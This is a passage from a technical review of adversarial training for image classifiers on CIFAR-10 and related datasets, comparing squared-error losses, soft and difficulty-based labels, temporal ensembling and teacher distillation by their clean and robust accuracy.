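The squared error also treats hard images differently, which may account for some of the gain. With two classes and probability $p$ for the correct one, the gradient with respect to the gap between the logits has size $1-p$ for the cross-entropy and $4p(1-p)^2$ for the squared error. At $p = 0.5$ both are 0.5. At $p = 0.01$ the cross-entropy gives 0.99 and the squared error only 0.04, so with the squared error an image that the network gets badly wrong has little effect on training. At $p = 0.9$ the gradients are 0.1 and 0.036, so there is also less pressure towards complete certainty. Both effects resemble what a softer label does to hard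 images. Pang and colleagues mention the first when they observe that the gradients of the KL divergence may focus on examples the network has not yet learned.

The theory also does not predict which loss will work. The bounds hold for plain distances, but in PGD training with ResNet-18 those distances did worse than the KL divergence. For example, clean accuracy never exceeded 70.02% with the sum of absolute differences, compared with about 83% with KL.

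### Separating the gain from the added data

SCORE is known mainly for its results with a million additional images from a generative model, which put it near the top of RobustBench in 2022. The table separates results with and without these images. All robust accuracies are measured with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the first four rows are averages over five runs.

| Network and data | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
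|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, original images | PGD, KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| ResNet-18, original images | PGD, squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| ResNet-18, original images | TRADES, KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, original images | TRADES, squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| Wide 28-layer, added images | Earlier method, KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| Wide 28-layer, added images | TRADES, squared error | 88.10% | 61.51% |
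| Wide 70-layer, added images | Earlier method, KL | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Wide 70-layer, added images | TRADES, squared error | 88.57% | 63.74% |

Without added images, the squared error raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 1.2 points and barely raised its clean accuracy. For TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.4. These results include clipping the loss at a threshold, which accounts for about 0.1 to 0.2 points of the robust gain. The rise from about 50% to more than 61% robust accuracy comes almost entirely from the larger networks and the added images, since the earlier method achieves the same rise with the KL divergence.

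With the same network and the same number of added images, the squared error is still ahead by 1.6 to 2.1 points in clean accuracy, but by less than one point in robust accuracy. The networks also differ in more than the loss. The squared-error networks in the table trained for half as many epochs as the earlier ones, which should hurt their accuracy, and used a TRADES weight of 4 instead of the usual 6, which favours clean accuracy. When Pang and colleagues kept the squared error and the wide 28-layer network and varied only the weight, average clean accuracy was 86.64% at a weight of 6 and 88.60% at a weight of 3, and robust accuracy was near 61% at both.

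At a weight of 6, the network is only 0.7 points more accurate on clean images than the earlier method, and equally robust. So most of the gain in clean accuracy at this scale depends on being able to lower the weight without losing robustness. The squared error may make this possible, but the paper does not report the same range of weights for the KL divergence, so the added images may be the reason instead.

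## Softer labels for the hardest examples

Dong, Liu and Shang used the same temperature and the same mixing share for every training image. Other researchers think the problem comes from the minority of images that are hardest for a network to classify under attack. They argue that a network can become fully confident about such an image only by memorising it, and that doing so reduces robustness. If so, the hard images need softer labels and the rest can keep theirs almost unchanged.

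### Memorising random labels

Dong and colleagues tested pure memorisation by training networks on random labels, which contain nothing to learn. TRADES fitted the training images and PGD training did not. They used CIFAR-10 and a wide 28-layer network, without data augmentation or other safeguards against overfitting. With random labels, the TRADES network correctly classified 99.80% of clean training images and 99.55% of attacked ones. With true labels, the figures were 99.73% and 99.65%. On test images, the network trained with true labels classified 77.53% correctly when clean and 37.47% under attack, compared with 9.79% and 0.15% for the network trained with random labels. Near-perfect accuracy on attacked training images therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything general.

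PGD training failed at every budget from 2/255 up, and larger networks, other optimisers and weaker attacks didn't help. The explanation that Dong and colleagues offer is unstable gradients. Let $J$ be the loss on the adversarial example, $L$ the loss on the clean one, and $K$ a limit on how fast the gradient of $L$ changes as the image changes. They prove that for two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

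$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

The last term doesn't shrink as the two settings get closer, because the attack may choose a very different perturbation after even a tiny update. This is an upper limit, so it allows sudden jumps in the gradient without proving that they happen, but the measured gradients did jump. PGD training also converged when it started with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. So the network had enough capacity, and the training procedure alone had prevented convergence. With true labels, PGD training does reach almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images.

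### Which images do the damage

Dong and colleagues think that a network learns the easy images first and memorises the hard ones later, and that robust overfitting begins when it does. As evidence, they report that robust overfitting disappears when the perturbation budget is small, which is when one-hot labels should suit the perturbed images best. They also found that the same images tend to be hard for different networks. When they ranked the training images by adversarial loss under two separately trained networks, the rank correlation was 0.85, meaning that the two rankings put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. For two different network designs, the correlation was 0.78. The images with the highest loss are hard for people to recognise, and some may be mislabelled.

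The agreement shows that difficulty is a property of the images rather than of one training run, but it doesn't show that fitting those images causes the overfitting. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested this more directly by training ResNet-18 on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. During PGD training, robust test accuracy did not decline with the 10,000 easiest images, but it did with 10,000 random ones. With the 10,000 hardest, the network hardly did better than guessing on test images, even after 600 epochs or with a different optimiser.

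Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) report the opposite result in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. Robust overfitting remained when they removed images with a large loss at epoch 100, but vanished when they removed images with a small loss. They conclude that the harm comes from images whose perturbations have become too weak to challenge the network. But they also found that most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell at epoch 100. Newly memorised images fit this description, because memorising an image lowers its loss. The two accounts may therefore describe many of the same images at different moments. This doesn't explain why overfitting continued without the large-loss images, though perhaps the network went on to memorise the next-hardest ones.

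### Temporal ensembling

The remedy that Dong and colleagues chose, temporal ensembling, comes from earlier work on learning with few or unreliable labels. The program keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each clean training image and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f(x_i)$$

The latest seven epochs make up about half of the average. The loss on the adversarial example $x'_i$ keeps the copied label and adds a penalty for straying from the average:

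$$-\log f_y(x'_i) + w \sum_k \left(f_k(x'_i) - \hat{p}_{i,k}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the average, rescaled so that it sums to 1, and the weight $w$ rises gradually to 30. At that weight the one-hot label has little influence. With two classes and an average of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives cat 0.61. For an easy image with an average of 0.98, the loss is lowest at 0.99. The method therefore softens the label only where the network has been unsure, and no one has to define which images are hard.

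Like TRADES, the method pulls the prediction on the attacked image towards the prediction on the clean one, but it averages the clean predictions over many epochs, so sudden memorisation late in training changes the target slowly. The table gives averages over three runs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test images, which probably makes the results in every row look slightly better than they should.

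| Training | Clean accuracy, best epoch | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.76% | 47.85% | 41.62% |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 82.36% | 50.37% | 49.36% |
| TRADES | 81.34% | 48.86% | 46.73% |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 83.66% | 49.40% | 48.77% |

For PGD training, robust accuracy rose by 2.5 points at the best epoch, but clean accuracy fell by 1.4. Plain label smoothing, which Dong and colleagues ran once, gave almost half of the robust gain at the best epoch and about a third at the last. Much of the benefit at the best epoch therefore comes from softening the labels in any way, while adapting them to each image matters more for preventing the later decline.

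### Removing the hardest images

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deals explicitly with hard images. The group includes all three researchers who proposed Adversarial Vertex Mixup. They score how hard an image is by how often the network misclassifies its clean version during the first 90 epochs of training, and they measure robustness with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a faster alternative to AutoAttack.

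A wide 28-layer network trained with PGD on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 87.19% clean and 51.80% robust accuracy. Removing the 10,000 easiest images changed these to 87.27% and 49.71%. Removing the 10,000 hardest instead raised robust accuracy to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy to 84.70%. This gain in robustness is unusual because extra images normally help a lot. Removing more than about 20% of the images lowered robust accuracy again, and the gain was smaller at smaller budgets.

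Some of the gain from removing hard images may come from a change in the mix of classes, because the hard images are mostly birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. With TRADES, removing the 5,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the 500 hardest from each class raised it only to 54.22%. With three other measures of difficulty, removing equal numbers from each class gave no gain.

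Lee and colleagues explain why an attack makes hard images so much harder. In a simple linear classifier, an image's pull on the weights is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the two-class softmax and $m$ is the image's margin. If the attack lowers every margin by 1, the pull rises from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy image with a margin of 5, and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image with a margin of 1.

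They then trained networks on nothing but the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Training budget | 10,000 easiest images | 10,000 hardest images |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.46% | 77.60% |
| 2/255 | 75.66% / 62.00% | 45.47% / 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% / 51.51% | 32.17% / 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% / 39.56% | 19.92% / 8.68% |

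Ordinary training learns almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, so the hard images contain patterns that identify their classes. Adversarial training at the usual budget learns practically nothing from them, and its robust accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing. This is most likely because an attacker can reverse the useful patterns in these images.

Lee and colleagues also left the 5,000 hardest images out of training and then attacked them. The network classified none of them correctly, whereas a network that had trained on them reached up to 100% accuracy. They had chosen these images for being misclassified, so the 0% is less surprising. The 100% is more informative, because the network must have fitted the images in a way that didn't carry over to similar ones.

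### A model with a memorisation feature

To explain these results, Lee and colleagues extend the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many faint ones. They add a memorisation feature, which represents whatever lets a network recognise a particular training image. The table gives each feature's average value for an image of class $y$. Nonzero features also contain noise with a standard deviation of 1.

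| Feature | Ordinary image | Hard image, in training | Hard image, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, $x_0$ | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Faint, $x_1$ to $x_d$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
| Memorisation, $x_{d+1}$ | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

The budget $\epsilon$ lies between $\beta\eta$ and $\eta$, so an attacker can reverse the faint features but not the robust one. The memorisation feature is as reliable as the robust one during training, but on new images it is just another faint feature.

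With $m$ ordinary and $n$ hard training images, adversarial training gives the faint features no weight, the robust feature a weight proportional to $m$, and the memorisation feature a weight proportional to $n$. Lee and colleagues derive two theorems from this. As $n$ grows, clean and robust accuracy both fall on new ordinary images. On new hard images, clean accuracy rises but robust accuracy falls. Overall clean accuracy rises as long as $n^3 \le \beta m^3$. With 10,000 hard and 40,000 ordinary images, this holds if $\beta$ is at least 0.016.

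The theorems match the pruning results, but their proofs make the questionable assumption that the classifier's bias, the constant added to its score, is not zero. The best bias is in fact zero, because the two classes are equally common and mirror each other. Each kind of image has only one feature with any weight, so without a bias the size of that weight cannot change the sign of the score. With $\eta = 2$, $\beta\eta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, ordinary images would then have 97.7% clean and 84.1% robust accuracy however many hard images were in the training set, and hard images would have 69.1% and 30.9%.

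The derivation also assumes that the attacker doesn't change features whose value is zero. If the attacker could change the memorisation feature of ordinary images, training would give that feature a positive weight only when $n\eta/(m+n)$ exceeds $\epsilon$. With 10,000 hard images out of 50,000, $n\eta/(m+n)$ is 0.4, well below 1, so the classifier would ignore the feature. The model makes the hypothesis precise, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

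A different theoretical argument supports the idea that memorising the training points is easier than learning to resist attacks on new data. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) considers $N$ well-separated training points with $D$ values each, and assumes that a network of moderate size can classify clean data. With roughly $ND$ extra parameters, a network can then resist every attack on its training points and stay accurate on clean data. To resist attacks on new data as well, a network may need a size exponential in $D$ in the worst case.

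### Difficulty proportional label smoothing

Since no one knows in advance how many images to remove, Lee and colleagues keep them all and soften their labels instead. Difficulty proportional label smoothing, or DPLS, trains as usual for 90 epochs and counts how often the network misclassifies each clean image. It rescales the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty $s$ of 0 and the hardest a difficulty of 1. From then on, with $C$ classes, the label is

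$$t_y = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s, \qquad t_k = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,s}{C-1} \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

The setting $\lambda$ is the probability that the true class keeps on the hardest image, and it is 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

| Image | Difficulty $s$ | True class | Each other class | Logit gap at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0 | 1 | 0 | No limit |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 4.4 |
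| Hardest | 1 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 2.2 |

A clear photograph of a ship that the network always classifies correctly keeps its one-hot label. A photograph of a dog that the network always misclassifies gets 0.5 for dog, and the cat class gets no more than the aeroplane class, even if the dog looks like a cat.

A further theorem supports pruning images at a threshold, although it is meant to show that the probability on the true class should rise in proportion to the strength of an image's robust feature. The quantity it optimises is linear in the labels, and each label must stay between 0.5 and 1, so the best label is 1 for images whose robust feature is stronger than their memorisation feature and 0.5 for the others. With two classes, a label of 0.5 removes the image's influence in the model. Proportional labels are still a sensible choice when the threshold is unknown.

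The next table gives the results at a budget of 8/255. SVHN is the house-number dataset, and STL-10 has larger images but only 5,000 for training. Uniform smoothing moves about the same total probability as DPLS (somewhat more on SVHN) but spreads it evenly over the images.

| Dataset and training | Clean, usual labels | Clean, DPLS | A³, usual labels | A³, uniform smoothing | A³, DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
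| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.19% | 87.13% | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.66% | 85.36% | 54.08% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 62.88% | 62.95% | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60.78% | 63.32% | 28.05% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| SVHN, PGD | 92.96% | 92.94% | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.84% | 92.33% | 47.46% | 46.37% | 49.05% |
| STL-10, PGD | 66.95% | 66.16% | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
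| STL-10, TRADES | 66.40% | 65.63% | 33.16% | 33.99% | 36.06% |

DPLS improved robust accuracy in every row, while uniform smoothing mostly made little difference, so which images get the softer labels seems to matter. Clean accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline except with TRADES on CIFAR-100, where it rose by 2.5 points.

The SVHN result for PGD training needs caution. Accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% against an ordinary PGD attack, but was only 42.01% under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking and treat it as peculiar to that dataset. The gain on CIFAR-10 looks real. It was 2.1 points under the Margin Decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues, and 1.0 point under the decision-only attack RayS, about half the gain under A³.

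DPLS also did better than giving hard images less weight in the loss. Using the same difficulty scores as weights gave 86.10% clean and 53.20% robust accuracy, each about a point below DPLS. A softened label keeps information about a hard image that a smaller weight partly discards. In a 200-epoch comparison, DPLS reached 53.98% robust accuracy, against 52.84% for temporal ensembling. DPLS helps less when training is already strong. For a network trained with an extra million generated images, it raised robust accuracy only from 57.26% to 57.81%.

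### Clean accuracy and the one-hot label

Clean accuracy fell when Lee and colleagues removed the images that fit one-hot labels worst. If one-hot labels simply lowered accuracy, relaxing them on those images should raise it. Lee and colleagues also gave the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images random labels and compared the results after 200 epochs of PGD training.

| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | A³ |
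|---|---|---|
| Copied labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Giving these images correct labels instead of random ones raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing the images raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points. Whether the label is right hardly matters for robustness, and the harm comes from making the network fit the image at all. This agrees with the shuffled-label experiment in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* and is hard to reconcile with the idea that copied labels do harm because they are wrong.

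Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, found a similar split on CIFAR-100. They call a training image atypical if networks classify it correctly much more often when trained on it than when not. By their threshold, about 40% of the training images are atypical. During PGD training of a ResNet-18, clean accuracy on the test images that resemble these rose to about 40%, while robust accuracy on them stayed near 10%.

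Memorising atypical images raised clean accuracy on other atypical images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on typical ones. On typical test images, a network trained without any atypical images reached 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy, against 85% and 44% for a network trained with all of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that some atypical images resemble another class. If a network memorises a plate that looks like an apple, it may start to mistake apples for plates. Ordinary training didn't show this side effect. Between the epoch with the best robust accuracy and the epoch with the best clean accuracy, overall clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points and robust accuracy fell by 5.5.

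Adversarial training may memorise too little to achieve the best clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* reports that a ResNet-50 classified 99.98% of its clean training images correctly after ordinary training, but only 97.23% and 86.03% after adversarial training at two increasing budgets. These budgets limited the overall size of the perturbation, not the change to each colour value. Test accuracy also fell, from 95.25% to 92.77% and 81.62%. The paper shows pairs of similar training and test images that the ordinary network got right and the adversarially trained one got wrong, as one would expect if the latter had never memorised the rare training image.

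For PGD training on CIFAR-10, a light version of DPLS with $\lambda = 0.9$ raised clean accuracy from 87.19% to 87.73% and robust accuracy from 51.80% to 52.37%. At $\lambda = 0.3$, robust accuracy peaked at 54.29%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.09%. The largest gain in clean accuracy was thus about half a point, while PGD training without DPLS is about eight points below the roughly 95% that ordinary training of the same kind of network reaches. Overconfidence on hard images can explain some of the lost robustness, but very little of that gap in clean accuracy.

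## Labels from a teacher model, and the features they preserve

Difficulty proportional label smoothing divides the probability it removes equally among the wrong classes, so the label doesn't show which of them the image resembles. A teacher's output can supply that detail. Dong, Liu and Shang used a teacher they had already trained adversarially. Other designs take the target from a network trained on clean images, which is more accurate but not robust, or from the network being trained, which adds very little computation.

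### Targets from a network trained on clean images

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train two networks side by side. Their method, LBGAT, shows clean images to a clean network $M_c$ and attacked images to a robust network $M_r$, and minimises

$$\mathrm{MSE}\left(M_r(x'),\,M_c(x)\right) + \mathrm{CE}\left(\mathrm{softmax}(M_c(x)),\,y\right)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, CE is the cross-entropy, and both networks output logits. The target for the adversarial example is the clean network's logits for the original image. Suppose these are 6 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for every other class. The first term reaches zero when the robust network outputs the same logits for the adversarial cat image, with a gap of 3 between cat and dog and 7 between cat and frog. Training on a one-hot label would keep widening both gaps.

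Cui and colleagues argue that the clean network's logits show which classes resemble each other. An ordinary network that misclassifies a dog will probably label it a cat, but an adversarially trained one may label it a truck with high confidence, because an attacker can push an image towards any class.

The one-hot label trains only the clean network, although the attack still uses it to find perturbations. Cui and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of the copied label by adding it to the robust network's loss as well. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.55% to 55.50%, while clean accuracy hardly changed, from 88.22% to 88.35%.

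Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, use a clean teacher differently. Their method, Low Temperature Distillation, first trains an ordinary network and divides its logits $z$ by a temperature $\tau$. The resulting soft labels go on the clean images:

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x),\,\mathrm{softmax}(z(x)/\tau)\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

This is the TRADES loss with a teacher's label in place of the one-hot label. The target for the adversarial example is still the network's own prediction on the clean example, so the teacher affects that target only indirectly.

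Despite the method's name, its labels are softer than the teacher's own output. The best temperature on CIFAR-10 was 5, which is low only compared with the temperatures used in defensive distillation. That older method trained the student at a high temperature and tested it at 1, which enlarged its logits, so the gradients vanished and attacks appeared to fail. Chen and Lee keep the student at a temperature of 1 in both training and testing.

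The table shows how temperature changes a label when the teacher's logits are 10 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for each other class. The last two columns give Chen and Lee's measurements for a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Each other class | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.150 | 0.055 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
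| 10 | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.081 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 15 | 0.172 | 0.123 | 0.088 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

At a temperature of 15, robust accuracy during training was almost 100%, but AutoAttack succeeded on every image. In the example, the gap between the cat and dog logits at that temperature is 0.33, smaller than the 0.75 gap of the smoothed network, for which PGD overestimated robustness.

### Targets from the network in training

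Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, argue that an ordinary network is a poor guide for training a robust one. They compared the outputs of two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The robust network had low confidence on images it misclassified and on CIFAR-100 images, most of which belong to classes absent from its training data, and its output changed little under attack. The ordinary network had high confidence on the CIFAR-100 images, and its output changed drastically under attack.

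Their method, ADR, therefore takes its teacher from the robust network itself. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_t + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_s$$

Temporal ensembling, by contrast, averages predictions. The teacher's softened probabilities for the clean image, $P = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t(x)/\tau)$, then go into a mixture with the copied label:

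$$t = \lambda_i P + (1-\lambda_i)\,\text{onehot}(y), \qquad \lambda_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\lambda - (P_{\max} - P_y)\right)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the teacher assigns probability 0.5 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.025 to each other class. If the photograph shows a cat, the target is 0.55 for cat and 0.27 for dog. If it shows a dog, the teacher is wrong by a margin of 0.2, so $\lambda_i$ falls to 0.7 and the target becomes 0.51 for dog and 0.35 for cat. The correction always gives the true class the highest probability. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the label depends more on the teacher as the teacher improves. The attack uses the same softened label as the training step.

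Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, average predictions instead of weights, and they include predictions on attacked images. Their self-guided label refinement uses

$$\tilde p \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde p + (1-\alpha)\left[\lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(x')\right], \qquad t = r\,\tilde p + (1-r)\,\text{onehot}(y)$$

A share $r$ of 0.2 gave the best robust accuracy at each temperature they tried. If the average prediction is again 0.5 for cat and 0.3 for dog, this share makes the target 0.90 for cat and 0.06 for dog, which is much closer to the copied label than ADR's target is.

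Yu and colleagues attribute the benefit of refined labels to reduced memorisation. During PGD training, the size of the loss gradient stays almost constant until the first cut in the learning rate and then keeps growing, as it does in ordinary training on mislabelled data. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels redrawn at random. With one-hot labels, the network eventually fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, but with refined labels its training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that had not been redrawn. Refined labels therefore resisted random errors, but these may not resemble the effect of copying a label to an adversarial example.

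### How much the labels contribute

The table compares each method on CIFAR-10 with the baseline that its paper used.

| Method and network | Baseline | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT, wide 34-layer | TRADES | 84.92% → 88.22% | 52.64% → 52.86% |
| LTD, wide 34-layer | TRADES | 84.92% → 85.63% | 53.08% → 55.09% |
| ADR, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.52% → 82.41% | 48.81% → 50.38% |
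| Self-guided refinement, ResNet-18 | PGD | 80.7% → 82.9% | 47.7% → 51.2% |

Only LBGAT gains much clean accuracy. TRADES can also reach 88.64% if its weight drops from 6 to 1, but its accuracy under AutoAttack then falls to 48.11%, nearly five points below LBGAT's at about the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the gain in clean accuracy is larger, from 56.50% with TRADES to 70.03% with LBGAT, and robust accuracy is near 27% for both. RobustBench lists that LBGAT network at 70.25% clean and 27.16% robust accuracy, with a note that Cui and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

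LTD's robust accuracy is two points higher than that of TRADES, but 1.3 of those points appear at a temperature of 1, where a confident teacher's label is almost one-hot. Differences in training may account for part of that 1.3-point gain, because Chen and Lee compared their networks with the published TRADES network. Softening the labels by raising the temperature from 1 to 5 added 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.7 of clean accuracy.

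ADR gains less over a baseline that trains with copied labels and keeps the averaged network, which ADR uses as its teacher. That network is more robust than the student would be without it. On ResNet-18, Wu and colleagues got 83.71% clean accuracy and 49.93% under AutoAttack with this baseline. Averaging alone therefore provides 1.1 points of the 1.6-point robust gain. Adding ADR's labels raised robust accuracy to 50.85% and lowered clean accuracy to 82.89%.

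On a wide 34-layer network, Wu and colleagues also added adversarial weight perturbation, which trains against small harmful changes to the weights as well as the image. With both additions, copied labels gave 87.42% clean and 55.01% robust accuracy, and ADR's labels gave 86.11% and 55.26%. The soft labels therefore raised robust accuracy by a quarter of a point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points when combined with the other improvements. Wu and colleagues had not tuned the temperature and mixing share for the larger network, so ADR might do somewhat better with tuning.

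Self-guided refinement has the largest robust gain in the table, partly because its baseline is low. Its gain over other soft labels on the same network is smaller. Plain smoothing reached 82.2% clean and 48.4% robust accuracy, and temporal ensembling reached 82.4% and 50.6%, within 0.6 points of the new method. The experiments with different temperatures suggest that a margin this small is within the noise. At $r=0$ the label is one-hot and the temperature has no effect, so three runs at different temperatures should have differed only by chance. Their robust accuracy under PGD was 43.7%, 45.7% and 45.8%.

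A teacher's labels can also change which classes benefit. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, found that giving hard classes sharper labels and easy classes softer ones made the hard classes more robust and left average robustness about the same.

### Features that are hard to learn under attack

Cui and colleagues and Chen and Lee reported gains from clean teachers, but researchers who train small robust networks from large robust teachers had found that clean teachers made the results worse. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, think both findings are right, depending on the size of the student.

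They ran five distillation methods, including LBGAT and LTD, all with clean teachers. With a wide 34-layer student, all five were 1.4 to 3.8 points more robust to a PGD attack than PGD training was. With ResNet-18, all five were 0.9 to 5.9 points less robust. Clean accuracy moved in the same direction, with one exception in each group. These results are consistent with the idea that a small network cannot follow a clean teacher, but two student networks are too few to establish it.

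Their explanation of the lost clean accuracy starts from a model that Allen-Zhu and Li developed for ordinary training. Each class has two features, and either one is enough to identify the class. In the example, 60% of a class's images show both features, 20% show only the first and 20% show only the second. An image of a car, for instance, might show its wheels, its headlights or both. The network learns one feature first.

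Ordinary training then always benefits from learning the other feature, because the network still misclassifies images that show only that feature. But when a network begins to learn a feature, its weights also pick up small traces of many unrelated features, which an attacker can exploit and which adversarial training removes only gradually. Learning the new feature therefore gives the attacker another way to make the network misclassify the 60% of images it could already classify.

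In Zhou and Pei's illustrative example, learning the second feature lowers the network's probability for the correct class from 0.52 to 0.21 on attacked images with both features, and raises it from 0 to 0.20 on images with only the second feature. The average drop in probability is 0.6 × 0.31, or 0.19, while the average gain is only 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.04. Training therefore does not push the network to start learning the second feature, and clean images with only that feature remain misclassified.

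Zhou and Pei chose these values rather than measuring them. The formula also implies that the obstacle is temporary. If the second feature's weights became as hard to attack as the first's, the images with both features would reach 0.55 and those with only the second 0.52, so both groups would gain. In this model, adversarial training loses accuracy because the first steps towards a useful feature raise the loss. The copied label is correct throughout, unlike in the label-noise account.

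Their own method, CKTAT, starts the robust network from the weights of the clean one, which has already learned both features. The loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

where $T^{\tau}(x)$ is the clean teacher's output for the clean image at a temperature of 5. Unlike LTD, CKTAT puts the teacher's label directly on the adversarial example. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

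| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.92% | 43.77% |
| TRADES | 82.40% | 48.72% |
| LBGAT | 78.93% | 42.68% |
| LTD, started from a clean network | 81.20% | 50.56% |
| CKTAT, $\beta = 0$ | 86.54% | 50.01% |
| CKTAT, $\beta = 6$ | 83.45% | 51.87% |

The PGD baseline probably overfitted, because other groups get 47% to 49% from ResNet-18 with early stopping. TRADES is the better comparison. CKTAT with $\beta = 0$ is 4.1 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images and 1.3 points more robust. It is also more accurate than PGD training on clean images.

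The head start explains only part of this. With $\beta = 6$, starting from random weights instead of the clean network's weights lowered clean accuracy by about one point and accuracy under PGD by 1.1 points. Using the teacher's label at a temperature of 1 instead of 5 lowered them by 1.8 and 3.4 points. Zhou and Pei consider softer labels easier to learn, but their argument about missing features doesn't explain why softness should matter more than the head start.

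### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* offers a reason why soft labels help. It defines cross-class features as those shared by several classes, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks, and class-specific features as those that belong to one class. Wheels help robust classification because they rule out frogs and deer. But they also raise the truck logit on a photograph of an automobile, and by the $p - t$ rule a one-hot label pushes that logit down as long as "truck" has any probability.

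Early in training the loss is high, and the network can reduce it using both wheels, which trucks also have, and features that only automobiles have. Later, according to the study's hypothesis, the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying less on wheels and more on the automobile-only features. It then has fewer features for classifying new attacked images, and robust overfitting follows. A teacher's label gives "truck" some probability on an automobile, so training penalizes reliance on wheels less.

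To measure this, the study splits each logit into contributions from the features in the network's last layer. If $g_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $W_{ij}$ its weight for class $i$, the contribution is $g_j(x)W_{ij}$. Averaging these contributions over the attacked test images of class $i$ gives one vector $A_i$ per class. The class attribution similarity, or CAS, adds up the cosine similarities between different classes and counts negative ones as zero:

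$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max\left(\frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\right)$$

Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can range from 0 to 90. The table gives CAS, followed by robust accuracy, for 18-layer networks after PGD training on CIFAR-10.

| Epoch | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 / 36.9% | 15.6 / 29.8% | 14.4 / 23.8% |
| Best | 25.6 / 47.8% | 18.9 / 38.7% | 17.5 / 31.3% |
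| Last | 9.0 / 42.5% | 8.7 / 34.1% | 8.4 / 28.1% |

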